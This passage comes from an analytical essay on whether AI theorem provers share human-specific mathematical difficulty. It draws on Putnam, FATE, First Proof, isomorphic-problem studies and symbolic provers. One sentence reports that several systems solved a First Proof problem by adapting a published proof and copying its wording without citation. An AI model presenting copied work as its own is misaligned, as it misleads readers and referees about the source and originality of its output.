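| B5 | 354 | 18 | 1,495 | yes |
| B6 | 494 | 21 | 1,019 | no |

The setters usually put easier problems earlier in each session, so a problem's position from 1 to 6 roughly indicates its difficulty for humans. Position has a rank correlation of 0.49 with AxiomProver's time. With only 12 problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.84, which is consistent with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. The correlation is 0.67 for tokens (0.09 to 0.91) and 0.27 for lines of Lean (−0.37 to 0.74). Time correlated more strongly with proof length (0.73), but in a sample this small the difference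 could easily be chance. Actual scores for each problem would measure human difficulty better than position does, but they could not narrow these intervals much.

#### Easy to see, laborious to check

Axiom lists A2 and B2 as problems that people find approachable but that are painstaking in Lean. A2 asks for the best upper and lower bounds on sin *x* of the form *c* · *x*(π − *x*). The prover's solution uses the fact that cos *x* is at most 1 − 4*x*²/π² between 0 and π/2. A graph makes this obvious, but the formal proof is one of the heaviest parts of the file. In B2, which compares two centres of mass, the proof of a simple claim that a quantity is positive takes over 60 lines.

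The published figures don't fully fit this account. B2 was solved second-fastest and had the second-shortest proof, so its proof was laborious only compared with the human argument. A2 fits the description better, because it took longer than A3 or A4, which come later in the session.

A5 shows most clearly how much work formalization can add, because the prover and Axiom's mathematicians used the same idea. The problem asks which patterns of rises and falls describe the most orderings of the numbers 1 to *n*. The idea is to cut an ordering at its largest or smallest entry and treat the two pieces separately. People can sketch this in a couple of paragraphs, but the Lean proof took 2,054 lines and 518 minutes, both the most of any problem. Ranking the 12 problems by running time alone would make A5 the hardest, although much of that time presumably went to bookkeeping.

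#### A problem that defeated the mathematicians

A6 starts with *b*₀ = 0 and defines each later term by

*b*ₙ₊₁ = 2*b*ₙ² + *b*ₙ + 1

The sequence *a*(0), *a*(1), *a*(2), … begins 0, 1, 4, 37, 2,776. The task is to show that, for every *k* ≥ 1, *a*(2^(*k*+1)) − 2*a*(2^*k*) is divisible by 2^(2*k*+2) but not by the next power of 2. For *k* = 1, *a*(4) − 2*a*(2) = 2,776 − 2 × 4 = 2,768, which is divisible by 16 but not by 32.

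Almost nobody at Axiom could solve the problem. One mathematician recognised the relevant theory and had the right idea but did not finish the proof. AxiomProver finished in about five hours according to Axiom, or 259 minutes according to the published log. Its proof differentiates a power series in a way Axiom calls wonderfully clunky. The proof is 588 lines long, shorter than the one for A1, the opening problem.

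This reversal is limited evidence, because Axiom's mathematicians worked on the problems at a party on the day of the exam, and AxiomProver solved A6 only after the exam had ended. AxiomProver also used more tokens on only two other problems. A6 was probably hard for both, but the prover continued until it had a solution. The mathematician's unfinished attempt suggests that much of the human difficulty lay in carrying out a long, delicate calculation, a task better suited to a machine with ample memory.

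#### Different routes

On two other problems, the prover used a different approach from Axiom's mathematicians. The task in A4 is to find the smallest matrix size for which 2,025 matrices can be arranged in a circle so that each commutes with its neighbours and no others. The mathematicians tried algebra and found constructions only for up to ten matrices. AxiomProver used projections onto lines in three-dimensional space. Two different projections commute only if their lines are perpendicular, so the prover just needed to arrange 2,025 lines in a circle, each perpendicular only to its neighbours. For B4, one mathematician had a solution that fits in a single picture, while the prover wrote 1,061 lines of case analysis.

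These contrasts involve only a handful of mathematicians. In a discussion among Lean users, Myers (2026) recommended comparing the range of AI solutions to a problem with the full range that human contestants found, rather than one AI solution with one human solution. Some contestants may well have thought of the projections in A4.

### Formalization cost and library coverage

A5 shows that formalization can slow a prover down, and the FATE benchmark shows that it can make one fail. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents algebra problems at several levels. FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honours or graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond. The tested models worked out a proof in prose and then wrote it in Lean. Experts marked the prose from one attempt per problem, whereas a Lean result counted as a success if any of 64 attempts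 compiled.

| Solver | FATE-H, prose | FATE-H, Lean | FATE-X, prose | FATE-X, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Doctoral students and postdocs in algebra | 73% | – | 21% | – |

On FATE-X, people failed on 79 per cent of their attempts and the provers failed on every problem in Lean. DeepSeek-R1 proved a third of the same problems in prose, a higher rate than that of the people, who had two and a half hours for five problems. For at least that third, the failure in Lean came from writing the proof formally, so the Lean results alone overstate how many failures people and provers share.

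Jiang and colleagues traced the errors in FATE-H attempts whose natural-language reasoning was correct. Of 71 such attempts by DeepSeek-R1, 70 cited Mathlib theorems that do not exist or misused real ones, and 70 contained mistakes in the use of Lean itself. Of 39 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 35 had the first kind of error and 36 had the second. Only three of the 110 Lean proofs departed from the reasoning that preceded them, so the attempts generally failed because of errors in formalizing a correct argument.

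The specialised prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, also reasoned less well in prose than DeepSeek-R1, though both began from the same base model. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 could sometimes find and fix a flaw in its argument, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tended to start again or only reword the argument. They suspect that the specialised training caused this, but did not test it. If they are right, training can give a prover a weakness that has little to do with human limits.

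Gaps in the formal library are a separate obstacle. Of the 100 problems in FATE-X, 38 use concepts that Mathlib lacked, with an average of 2.4 such concepts per problem. The benchmark supplies the missing definitions, but a prover has to derive the basic facts about them, and the models rarely tried to prove such lemmas. No model solved any of the 38 problems, but none solved any of the other 62 either, so library gaps were not the only barrier.

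These were models from 2025, and AxiomProver's Putnam results show that formal provers have since become much better at Lean. Yet the problem persists in research mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) asked five AI models to prove or refute 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled 3 per cent and the others none. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model may find a correct argument and still fail to formalize it. The argument might depend on a standard result that Mathlib lacks, and formalizing that result could take more work than the new argument itself. Mathematicians had not solved any of these problems either, so they share every failure with the models, but the difficulty of formalization could account for an unknown number of the models' failures.

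Magenta, the system that solved the 2026 olympiad, uses a language model to classify each failed proof as a mathematical error or a Lean coding error. It returns mathematical errors to the model that proposes solutions and sends coding errors to the model that writes Lean. If experts checked a sample of these labels, researchers could use them to exclude formalization failures before comparing a prover with people.

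### Unpublished research problems

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests whether AI systems can solve problems that people have solved but not yet published. It does not use Lean. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten such problems to four systems in the spring of 2026. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. The systems answered in prose, and 30 experts refereed the results without knowing which system had produced them.

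Between them, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. None of the systems made substantial progress on problem 4, in metric geometry. Some found arguments for problems 3, 5 and 9 that differed from the human ones, and a new approach to problem 5, on random differential equations, impressed the referees. Referees repeatedly noticed that the systems spelled out routine steps and passed quickly over the hardest ones.

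People had already solved all ten problems in this batch, so it cannot reveal problems that defeat both people and the systems. The organisers had also tried the candidate problems on several public models beforehand, and those models solved none of the final ten. The results can still indicate which kinds of human-solved problems the systems miss. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting the contributor's published proof of a similar result, in places copying its wording without citing it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder, but tended to be further from the existing literature in subject or method.

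If Williams is right, some of these failures came from the limits of the human-written record. This is related to inherited difficulty, except that the specialists who contributed the problems had overcome it themselves. Distance from the literature could slow down other mathematicians too, but First Proof did not ask any to attempt the problems under the same conditions. Johannes Schmitt, whose team built the most successful system, explained some of the failures differently, saying that the system lacked one unexpected idea that closes the last gap in the human proof.

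For a third batch, in October 2026, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) allowed problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Schmitt's team improved from six correct solutions to nine. The other four systems solved seven, four, three and none. The team's two scores are not strictly comparable because the problems were new, and neither batch tested formal proof.

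### A five-page proof that people missed

In December 2026, an AI model settled the invariant subspace problem, which people had failed to solve for decades. The problem concerns linear operators, which generalise matrices to infinitely many dimensions. Every square matrix of complex numbers maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space likewise maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space.

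Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs a Hilbert space operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Mathematicians had considered this kind of answer before. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read published counterexamples in other kinds of spaces, Enflo's in a paper of about 100 pages.

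The proof is five pages long, so its length was not what stopped people, at least those who could cite the existing literature. It may still have been hard to find, because a short proof can be intrinsically hard to discover, as the cap set was.

The success would be evidence of human-specific difficulty only if it took little effort for a reasoner without the human limitation and was not one lucky result among many failures. OpenAI's announcement of solutions to ten other open problems comes closer to meeting these conditions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens used to find all ten cost roughly $2,000. But OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success. Without a list of those attempts, nobody can tell whether the model is good at finding proofs that people miss or whether a few such proofs happened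 to be within its reach.

People may also miss a proof because few looked for it. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure and had solutions that were straightforward variations on known techniques. Such problems may not have been very difficult for people. This explanation does not apply to the invariant subspace problem, or to the most famous of the Erdős problems that AI has settled, on which mathematicians had published many papers. But Adamczewski and Bloom add that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to an existing method.

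If that is what happened here, mathematicians might have missed the proof for ordinary human reasons. Perhaps the ingredients lay in different specialities, or most experts expected the opposite answer. To check this, historians would need to find out when the last ingredient became available, since a proof that depends on a recent theorem has not been within reach for decades. If Claude learned from the same literature as the experts, its success is also evidence against one strong version of inheritance, in which a model trained on human mathematics cannot find what its sources overlooked.

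## Changing the presentation while keeping the mathematics fixed

Contest and research problems differ in length, subject, wording and familiarity at once, so a failure on one has several possible causes. Isomorphic problems, which have the same logical structure but different wording, names or imagery, remove some of these causes. If a solver does better on one version than another, the difference must come from the presentation or what the solver already knew. For example, people find 73 × 27 easier than LXXIII × XXVII, although the product is the same.

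In the linear model of inheritance, isomorphic versions share the same intrinsic hardness *I*, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts the difficulty of one version from that of the other:

change in human difficulty = Δ*H*

change in prover difficulty = λΔ*H* + Δ*M*

Unlike a correlation, this comparison doesn't depend on how much intrinsic hardness *I* varies across problems. If the new presentation doesn't change the machine-only difficulty *M*, dividing the change in difficulty for the prover by the change for humans, Δ*H*, gives λ, the degree to which the prover inherits human-specific difficulty. Most tests of provers either change *M* or don't measure Δ*H*.

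### The Tower of Hanoi in disguise

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver moves one disk at a time, always from the top of a peg, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. With three disks there are 3³ = 27 arrangements. In 1974 John Hayes and Herbert Simon began to study versions of the puzzle disguised as problems about monsters holding globes. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) summarises this work and gives the rules of two versions.

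In the Monster Move problem, three monsters pass around three globes of different sizes. A monster with two globes can pass only the larger one, and no monster can receive a globe while holding a larger one. The globes correspond to the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and the monsters to the pegs. In the Monster Change problem, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's globe can change, and no globe can change to the size of a larger monster's globe. In this version, the monsters correspond to the disks and the three sizes to the pegs. Both problems have 27 arrangements, and the moves connect them in the same way.

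People took about twice as long on Change problems as on Move problems. When Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider range of versions in 1985, the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original with disks and pegs. All versions have the same number of options at each step and the same shortest solution length, so neither can explain the differences. The differences were much smaller in later experiments where people solved the puzzles on a computer, so the ratios depend on the set-up.

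Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon traced the differences to working memory. To check whether a move is legal in the Move problem, a person compares two globes. This is quick if one monster holds both, and slower if the person has to remember the size of one monster's globe while looking at another's. In the Change problem, the person must also imagine the globe at its new size before comparing it, so they have to keep one more item in mind for every move.

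The extra load slowed individual moves, but not enough to explain the total times. It also prevented people from planning. They spent most of their time on slow exploratory moves, some of them illegal, and ended this phase no closer to the goal than when they started. Practice made the rules easier to remember, which freed enough memory to plan two moves ahead. People then finished within about a minute, whichever version of the problem they had.

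Kotovsky and Kushmerick built this explanation into a program with 21 hand-written rules and room for about five items in its working memory. Remembering a rule initially takes up four or five of these places in the Change problem and three or four in the Move problem. The program reproduced the relative difficulty of the problems and the two phases. They based the limits on human experiments, so the program is not independent evidence about other reasoners, but it shows that a memory limit is enough to produce the pattern. A program that searched all 27 arrangements would do the same work on both versions, so the difference between them is a clear case of human-specific difficulty.

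### Believable and unbelievable arguments

People also reason better when the logically correct answer agrees with what they believe, which psychologists call a content effect. The premises "all students read" and "some people who read are professors" do not imply that some students are professors, and most people see this. Replacing "are professors" with "write essays" leaves the argument's invalid form unchanged, but many people then accept it. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

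In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave new problems of this kind to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2. On syllogisms, short arguments like the one above, people and all five models were more accurate when the logically correct answer agreed with common belief. Even among problems of the same type, the syllogisms that people found harder tended to be harder for the models too.

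Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose the cards that would test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right choice is D and 7, since only a D paired with some other number would break the rule, but people often choose D and 3. They tend to do better when the rule is realistic, for example when the cards show two drinks and two ages and the rule is that drinkers of alcohol must be at least 21.

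People in this experiment had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Overall, they did not do significantly better than that. Only the slowest 15 per cent, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, did better than chance, and only on realistic rules. The models also did better on realistic rules, although for two of the five the advantage was only marginally significant. The larger models were generally more accurate than people. When people were wrong, they tended to choose the two cards named in the rule, while models more often chose a card like F, which cannot break the rule.

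Later models, including several Gemini models tested by Lampinen and colleagues, also show the effect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work that extends the finding to other rules of propositional logic. Writing out the reasoning helps. Given suitable worked examples, a strong model that had shown a large content effect on the Wason task became fairly accurate even on arbitrary and nonsensical rules.

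The effect was still the subject of a research competition in 2026. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes its data as 960 syllogisms, balanced so that valid and invalid arguments are equally likely to be believable. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that the organisers reduce a system's accuracy score according to the size of its content effect. One entry, *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), trained small models on a mix of ordinary language and logical notation. This significantly reduced their bias, but the best model scored only 27.8 per cent on the combined measure. A model that answered at random would have no content effect, so a small effect means little without high accuracy.

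Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the similarity between people and models. Models may copy faulty inferences from human text. They may instead acquire the bias independently, because most human writing is believable and expecting believable statements therefore helps a model predict text, just as the same expectation helps people in everyday life. Only copying is clearly inheritance in the sense used here. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not vary the models' training data.

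These studies did not include formal provers. Lean would reject a proof of an invalid argument however believable its conclusion, so content effects cannot produce false successes. They could still cause failures by steering a prover towards a plausible but false claim, much as the misleading pattern in problem 6 of the 2025 IMO could.

### Renaming the natural numbers

The Natural Number Game is a tutorial in which beginners learn Lean by proving basic facts about addition, multiplication and inequalities. According to *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025), it is a rite of passage for many of them. The game defines its own natural numbers and builds everything from them, so its proofs need nothing from Mathlib.

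*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) builds the Obfuscated Natural Number Game from 68 problems by scrambling the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems. It uses six noise levels, from the original names to completely random ones. At noise level λ, each character is replaced with probability λ^2.5, and has smaller probabilities of being deleted or followed by an extra character. The chance of replacement is about 2 per cent at λ = 0.2, 28 per cent at λ = 0.6 and 100 per cent at λ = 1.

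Five models attempted every problem five times at each level. They received the definitions, the earlier theorems and a list of permitted tactics, and they wrote each proof without feedback from Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a specialised formal prover, and the other four are general language models.

| Model | Type | Change in accuracy across levels | *p*-value for accuracy | Change in response time |
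|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general | significant drop | 0.024 | significantly slower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general | significant drop | 0.0001 | significantly slower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | not significant | 0.157 | significantly slower |
| GPT-5 | reasoning | not significant | 0.086 | significantly slower |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | formal prover | not significant | 0.308 | significantly slower |

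Li concludes that the three reasoning models kept the same accuracy and that the other two rely on matching familiar patterns. The contrast is suggestive, but a *p*-value of 0.086 is weak evidence that nothing changed, especially with only five runs per level. The test is also for any difference in accuracy among the six levels, not for a steady decline. Partly scrambled names sometimes lowered accuracy more than random ones, perhaps because a half-recognisable name is misleading.

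Li attributes the slowdown to a more intensive search or to reconstructing what the symbols mean. But random strings also tend to break into more tokens than familiar words, so a model may need longer to write the same proof.

A loss of accuracy after theorem names are scrambled would show that a model uses human vocabulary, but not that it has human reasoning limits. From the name add_comm, a model familiar with Lean can infer that the theorem says *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, and it may remember proofs that use the theorem. Scrambling the name removes that help. A prover trained entirely on a machine-written library with machine-chosen names would presumably lose accuracy in the same way if those names were scrambled. In the linear model, this is a change in *M*. Scrambled names would probably slow people down too, but a prover could have the same difficulty without having a person's small working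 memory.

Nor does steady accuracy show that a model reasoned from the axioms alone. Suppose the scrambled game has an object *q*, a function *k* and an operation ⋄ such that

*x* ⋄ *q* = *x*

*x* ⋄ *k*(*y*) = *k*(*x* ⋄ *y*)

Anyone who knows how logicians define addition will recognise it here, with *q* as zero and *k* as "add one". A model that recognises it can use what it has learned about arithmetic. Li acknowledges this possibility and reports that no model translated the symbols back or mentioned the standard axioms. This is only mild evidence that the models did not recognise addition, because a model can use a similarity without writing it down. Li suggests that a stricter test would use entirely new axioms, although the new theory would have no familiar version to compare it with.

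### Rewriting theorems without changing their meaning

In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) changed more than names and tested specialised provers on rewritten statements. A language model rewrote each MiniF2F problem in 5 to 15 ways, for example by reordering an equation or expanding a square. After they removed rewrites that made a problem needlessly complicated or too simple, 5,726 statements remained. Each comes with Lean proofs that it and the original imply each other.

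All the provers did worse on a randomly chosen rewrite than on the original wording. Without written reasoning, and with eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 dropped from 78.4 to 71.1 per cent on the validation half of MiniF2F, but only from 61.7 to 59.7 per cent on the test half. Olejniczak and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the original validation wordings having influenced which model was chosen during development. If they are right, the larger drop reflects familiarity with particular statements rather than a human difficulty with the mathematics.

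They also conclude that provers which reason before writing Lean are less sensitive to wording. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's results support this on the validation half, where the loss was 7.3 points without reasoning and 2.2 with it, but not on the test half, where the loss was 2.0 points without reasoning and 2.5 with it. Goedel-Prover-V2, another reasoning prover, lost 2.9 points on the test half with one attempt and 0.8 with 32.

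Results on some individual problems changed much more than these averages. In several cases DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at the original statement but proved a rewritten version in 8, or even all, of 16 attempts. If people had also failed on the original, a researcher would have counted a shared failure, even though the prover could prove an equivalent theorem. Trying several wordings before recording a failure would avoid this. When Olejniczak and colleagues divided 64 attempts equally among eight rewrites, the prover solved 68.8 per cent of the test problems, compared with 66.8 per cent when all 64 attempts used the original.

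Logically equivalent statements can differ slightly in difficulty in Lean. A mathematician treats *n* + 1 and 1 + *n* as the same, but Lean may reject a proof written for one when the theorem uses the other. The repair takes only a step or so, which adds little to the intrinsic hardness of a long proof, but a prover that writes the whole proof at once can fail by leaving it out.

### Variations that change the problem

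Some benchmarks instead vary the mathematics slightly and assume that the difficulty stays about the same. Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, started from 75 simple inequalities that they had proved in Lean, and made two variants of each. Take the fact that *x*² + *y*² ≥ 2*xy*, with *x* and *y* not negative. Their duplication method copies it with new variables and multiplies the two copies:

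(*x*² + *y*²)(*z*² + *w*²) ≥ 4*xyzw*

Their substitution method replaces each variable, for example with its square:

*x*⁴ + *y*⁴ ≥ 2*x*²*y*²

Anyone who can prove the original should need only a line or two more to prove either variant, but provers often failed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with 3,200 attempts per problem, for the 25 inequalities based on AM-GM (the arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean).

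| Prover | Original | Duplicated | Substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Kimina-Prover (7B) | 80 | 44 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | 96 | 84 | 76 |

The conference abstract of *Ineq-Comp* adds that a gap remains even for the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is nearly a hundred times larger.

The provers' choice of method explains much of this. Most relied on a Lean tactic called nlinarith, which tries to derive an inequality from facts such as "squares are not negative". In their comments, they often named the right classical inequality or a sensible way to split the problem, but they didn't use it in the Lean code. nlinarith is poorly suited to duplicated problems because they involve many more products of variables. The original example has two variables and degree 2, which allows 6 different products up to that degree, while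 the duplicated one has four variables and degree 4, which allows 70. A prover that splits the problem in two avoids the larger calculation.

Zhao and colleagues' results were mixed when they gave models a Lean proof of the original inequality, although they describe performance as still poor. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a general reasoning model, could sometimes reuse the proof. With 128 attempts, its success rate rose from 33 to 84 per cent on duplicated problems based on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but fell from 19 to 16 per cent on those about means.

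If the variants are easy for people, Δ*H* is close to zero and the provers' trouble must come from *M*. This would be evidence of a weakness that provers did not inherit from human reasoning. OpenAI's o3 handled similar problems well in ordinary prose, which also points to the difficulty of working in Lean. But the claim that the variants are easy for people rests on the judgement of researchers with olympiad experience, and Zhao and colleagues report no trial in which people attempted both versions.

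Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, tested how much language models depend on having seen published problems. They collected 522 Putnam problems with answers that a computer can check, and wrote programs that generate new versions of 100 of them. In 63 cases only the wording and variable names change, and in the other 37 the constants change too. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 41.9 per cent of the originals correctly, and its score fell by 19.6 points on the variations. Every other model also scored lower on the variations. The models wrote ordinary prose and were graded on their final answers, so the result does not carry over directly to formal provers.

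Renaming variables preserves a problem's logical structure, but changing constants may not. For example, the tiling problem from the 2025 IMO would need a different argument on a 2,026 by 2,026 grid, because 2,026 is not a square number. Gulati and colleagues chose problems whose difficulty they expected to stay the same, and memorised solutions are a plausible reason for the drop in scores. Separate scores for the 63 renamed problems would test this more cleanly than the combined figure.

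| Comparison | What changes | Logical structure |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi versions | objects and the wording of the rules | same |
| Syllogisms, believable or not | subject matter | same |
| Wason task, realistic or arbitrary rule | subject matter | same |
| Obfuscated Natural Number Game | names | same |
| Rewritten MiniF2F | notation and algebraic form | equivalent, but Lean proofs may differ slightly |
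| Ineq-Comp, duplication | adds a second copy of the inequality | changed |
| Ineq-Comp, substitution | replaces variables with expressions | changed |
| Putnam-AXIOM, names only | wording and variable names | same |
| Putnam-AXIOM, constants | numbers in the problem | changed, sometimes substantially |

### A crossed design

None of these studies varied intrinsic hardness and human-specific difficulty separately in the same set of formal problems. A crossed design would do this by taking theorems of low and high intrinsic hardness and stating each one in two forms, one easier for people to work with than the other. The percentages below are invented to show what a prover's results might look like.

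| | Low hardness, friendly form | Low hardness, unfriendly form | High hardness, friendly form | High hardness, unfriendly form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without inheritance | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| With inheritance | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Both provers do worse on the harder theorems, which confirms that the test can detect difficulty. Changing the form affects only the prover with inheritance. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1.5 on the easier theorems and by the same factor, from 0.67 to 0.25, on the harder ones.

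Human results on the same theorems would turn this into an estimate of λ. Suppose the unfriendly form lowers people's pass rate from 80 to 50 per cent, so that their odds fall from 4 to 1. Measuring difficulty by the logarithm of the odds gives

λ = ln(4/1.5) / ln(4/1) ≈ 0.71

provided that the change of form adds no machine-only difficulty.

Detecting the drop from 80 to 60 per cent takes about 80 problems per cell. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the standard approximation is

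*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 78

Detecting a drop from 80 to 70 per cent would take about 290 problems per cell, and detecting a drop of 2.9 points, which is what Goedel-Prover-V2 lost on rewritten problems, would take more than 4,500. Using the same theorems in both forms reduces the number of problems needed. If the prover solved 25 per cent of the theorems only in the friendly form and 5 per cent only in the unfriendly one, fewer than 60 pairs would be enough to detect the 20-point drop.

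#### Testing the presentation on people first

The researchers must first check that the unfriendly form is harder for people. If it isn't, Δ*H* is zero, and even a prover with full inheritance would produce the pattern 80, 80, 40, 40. A drop would be equally uninformative, because it could come only from a difficulty that people do not have.

Testing people is more reliable than relying on intuition about which presentation they will find harder. Lampinen and colleagues asked participants to rate how believable the statements used in the study were, and gave people the same problems as the models. The human data showed that most participants did no better than chance on the Wason task, so an arbitrary rule could hardly lower their performance.

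The human participants should also resemble the people whose work the prover learned from. Mathematical training is associated with better performance on abstract versions of the Wason task, though Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians still solved fewer than half. A presentation that confuses the general public might hardly trouble Mathlib's contributors, in which case a prover trained on their proofs would have little of that difficulty to learn from them.

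Each person should see only one version of a theorem, because practice on one version can affect performance on another. This effect can be slow to appear. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had solved a Move problem had no advantage on their first attempt at a Change problem, but had one by their third.

Researchers could, for example, use the Tower of Hanoi, stating in Lean that one arrangement can be reached from another under either the Move rules or the Change rules. They could make the problems harder by choosing arrangements further apart. Lean proofs that each version implies the other would guard against accidental changes of meaning. With three disks, a prover could succeed by checking all 27 arrangements, so the puzzles would need more disks for provers to sometimes fail. Those puzzles would be very hard for people, who may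 need smaller ones or more time.

Even a drop on materials that meet all these conditions would need a further check, because a language model can have trouble keeping track of many items for reasons specific to the model. In that case, the Change rules would add to *M* as well as *H*. Comparing provers with different training data could help separate these causes. The design is also of little use for studying proofs that depend on an idea nobody has had, since changing the names or imagery usually does not supply the idea.

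## Provers built without human proofs

Comparisons of provers with different training data are easiest to interpret when one of the provers has never seen a human proof. If that prover fails on the same theorems as people, human proofs cannot be the source of its difficulty. The studies of macaques and satisfiability solvers applied this reasoning to puzzles, and with a few provers, researchers can apply it to theorems.

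Human choices can still influence a prover built without human proofs. The table ranks some systems roughly by how much human material goes into them, from least to most.

| System | Human proofs or mathematical text | Human-written training problems | Other human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo, which invents its own problems | none | none | axioms, logical rules, search method |
| Vampire, Prover9 and EQP, all symbolic provers | none | none | search rules and settings that experts refined |
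| AlphaGeometry, a geometry prover | none | none | geometry rules, list of constructions |
| TacticZero, which learns by trial and error | none | yes | tactics |
| AlphaGeometry2 | pretraining text for some of its models | none beyond that text | geometry rules, list of constructions |
| NanoProof | pretraining text and 92,927 proof trees | yes | Mathlib and its tactics |

### Difficulty ratings for symbolic provers

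Researchers test symbolic provers on the TPTP library, a collection of problems first released in 1993. Each problem has a difficulty rating based entirely on the provers' results. The maintainers first sort the problems into classes of similar logical form. Within each class, they discard any prover if another solves all the problems it solves and at least one more. A problem's rating is the fraction of the remaining provers that fail to solve it.

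Suppose prover A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, prover B solves 1 and 2, prover C solves 1 and 4, and none of them solves 5. B is excluded because A solves every problem B solves, plus problem 3. Problem 1 gets a rating of 0, problems 2, 3 and 4 get 0.5, and problem 5 gets 1.

The ratings don't use human results, so human proofs could not explain a correlation between the ratings and human difficulty scores. But the ratings don't measure intrinsic hardness either. They fall when provers improve, although the problems stay the same, and they depend on which provers took part. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of two leading symbolic provers, Vampire and Prover9, on about 770 TPTP problems that at least one of them solved. Both solved about 60 per cent of the problems, Vampire alone solved another 20 per cent, and Prover9 alone solved the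 rest. Even when provers don't learn from human proofs, the problems that are hard for one can be quite different from those that are hard for another.

### The Robbins problem

In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington published three equations that define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "true" and "false". If + means "or" and *n* means "not", the first two equations allow the terms of a sum to change order and grouping. The third is

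*n*(*n*(*x*) + *y*) + *n*(*n*(*x*) + *n*(*y*)) = *x*

Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace it:

*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

Neither of them could prove this. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, the logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to many students and colleagues, who did not solve it either. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, recounts that mathematicians and computer scientists worked on it from the early 1980s without significant progress. In October 1996, the symbolic prover EQP found a proof after searching for about eight days.

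For over a decade, neither mathematicians nor researchers using symbolic provers solved the problem. The provers' difficulty with it could not have come from human proofs.

The eventual success depended on human work. Steven Winker had shown by hand, with some insight from provers' searches, that the conjecture follows if every algebra satisfying Robbins's equations contains elements *C* and *D* with *n*(*C* + *D*) = *n*(*C*). EQP only had to prove that such elements exist. By 1996 a prover had also proved Winker's result, so provers could do both parts once a person had chosen where to divide the problem. As in the earlier example of a ten-step search, much of the difficulty lay in finding the intermediate goal.

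### Twenty-two million implications

The mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024. It concerns magmas, which are sets with an operation ⋄ that combines any two elements into one. The project's participants took the 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times, such as *x* ⋄ *y* = *y* ⋄ *x*, and determined for every pair whether the first implies the second.

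This produces about 22 million problems, and nobody picked them one by one. The collection therefore avoids a weakness of contest benchmarks, which rarely include problems that are easy for a machine but that no person could solve.

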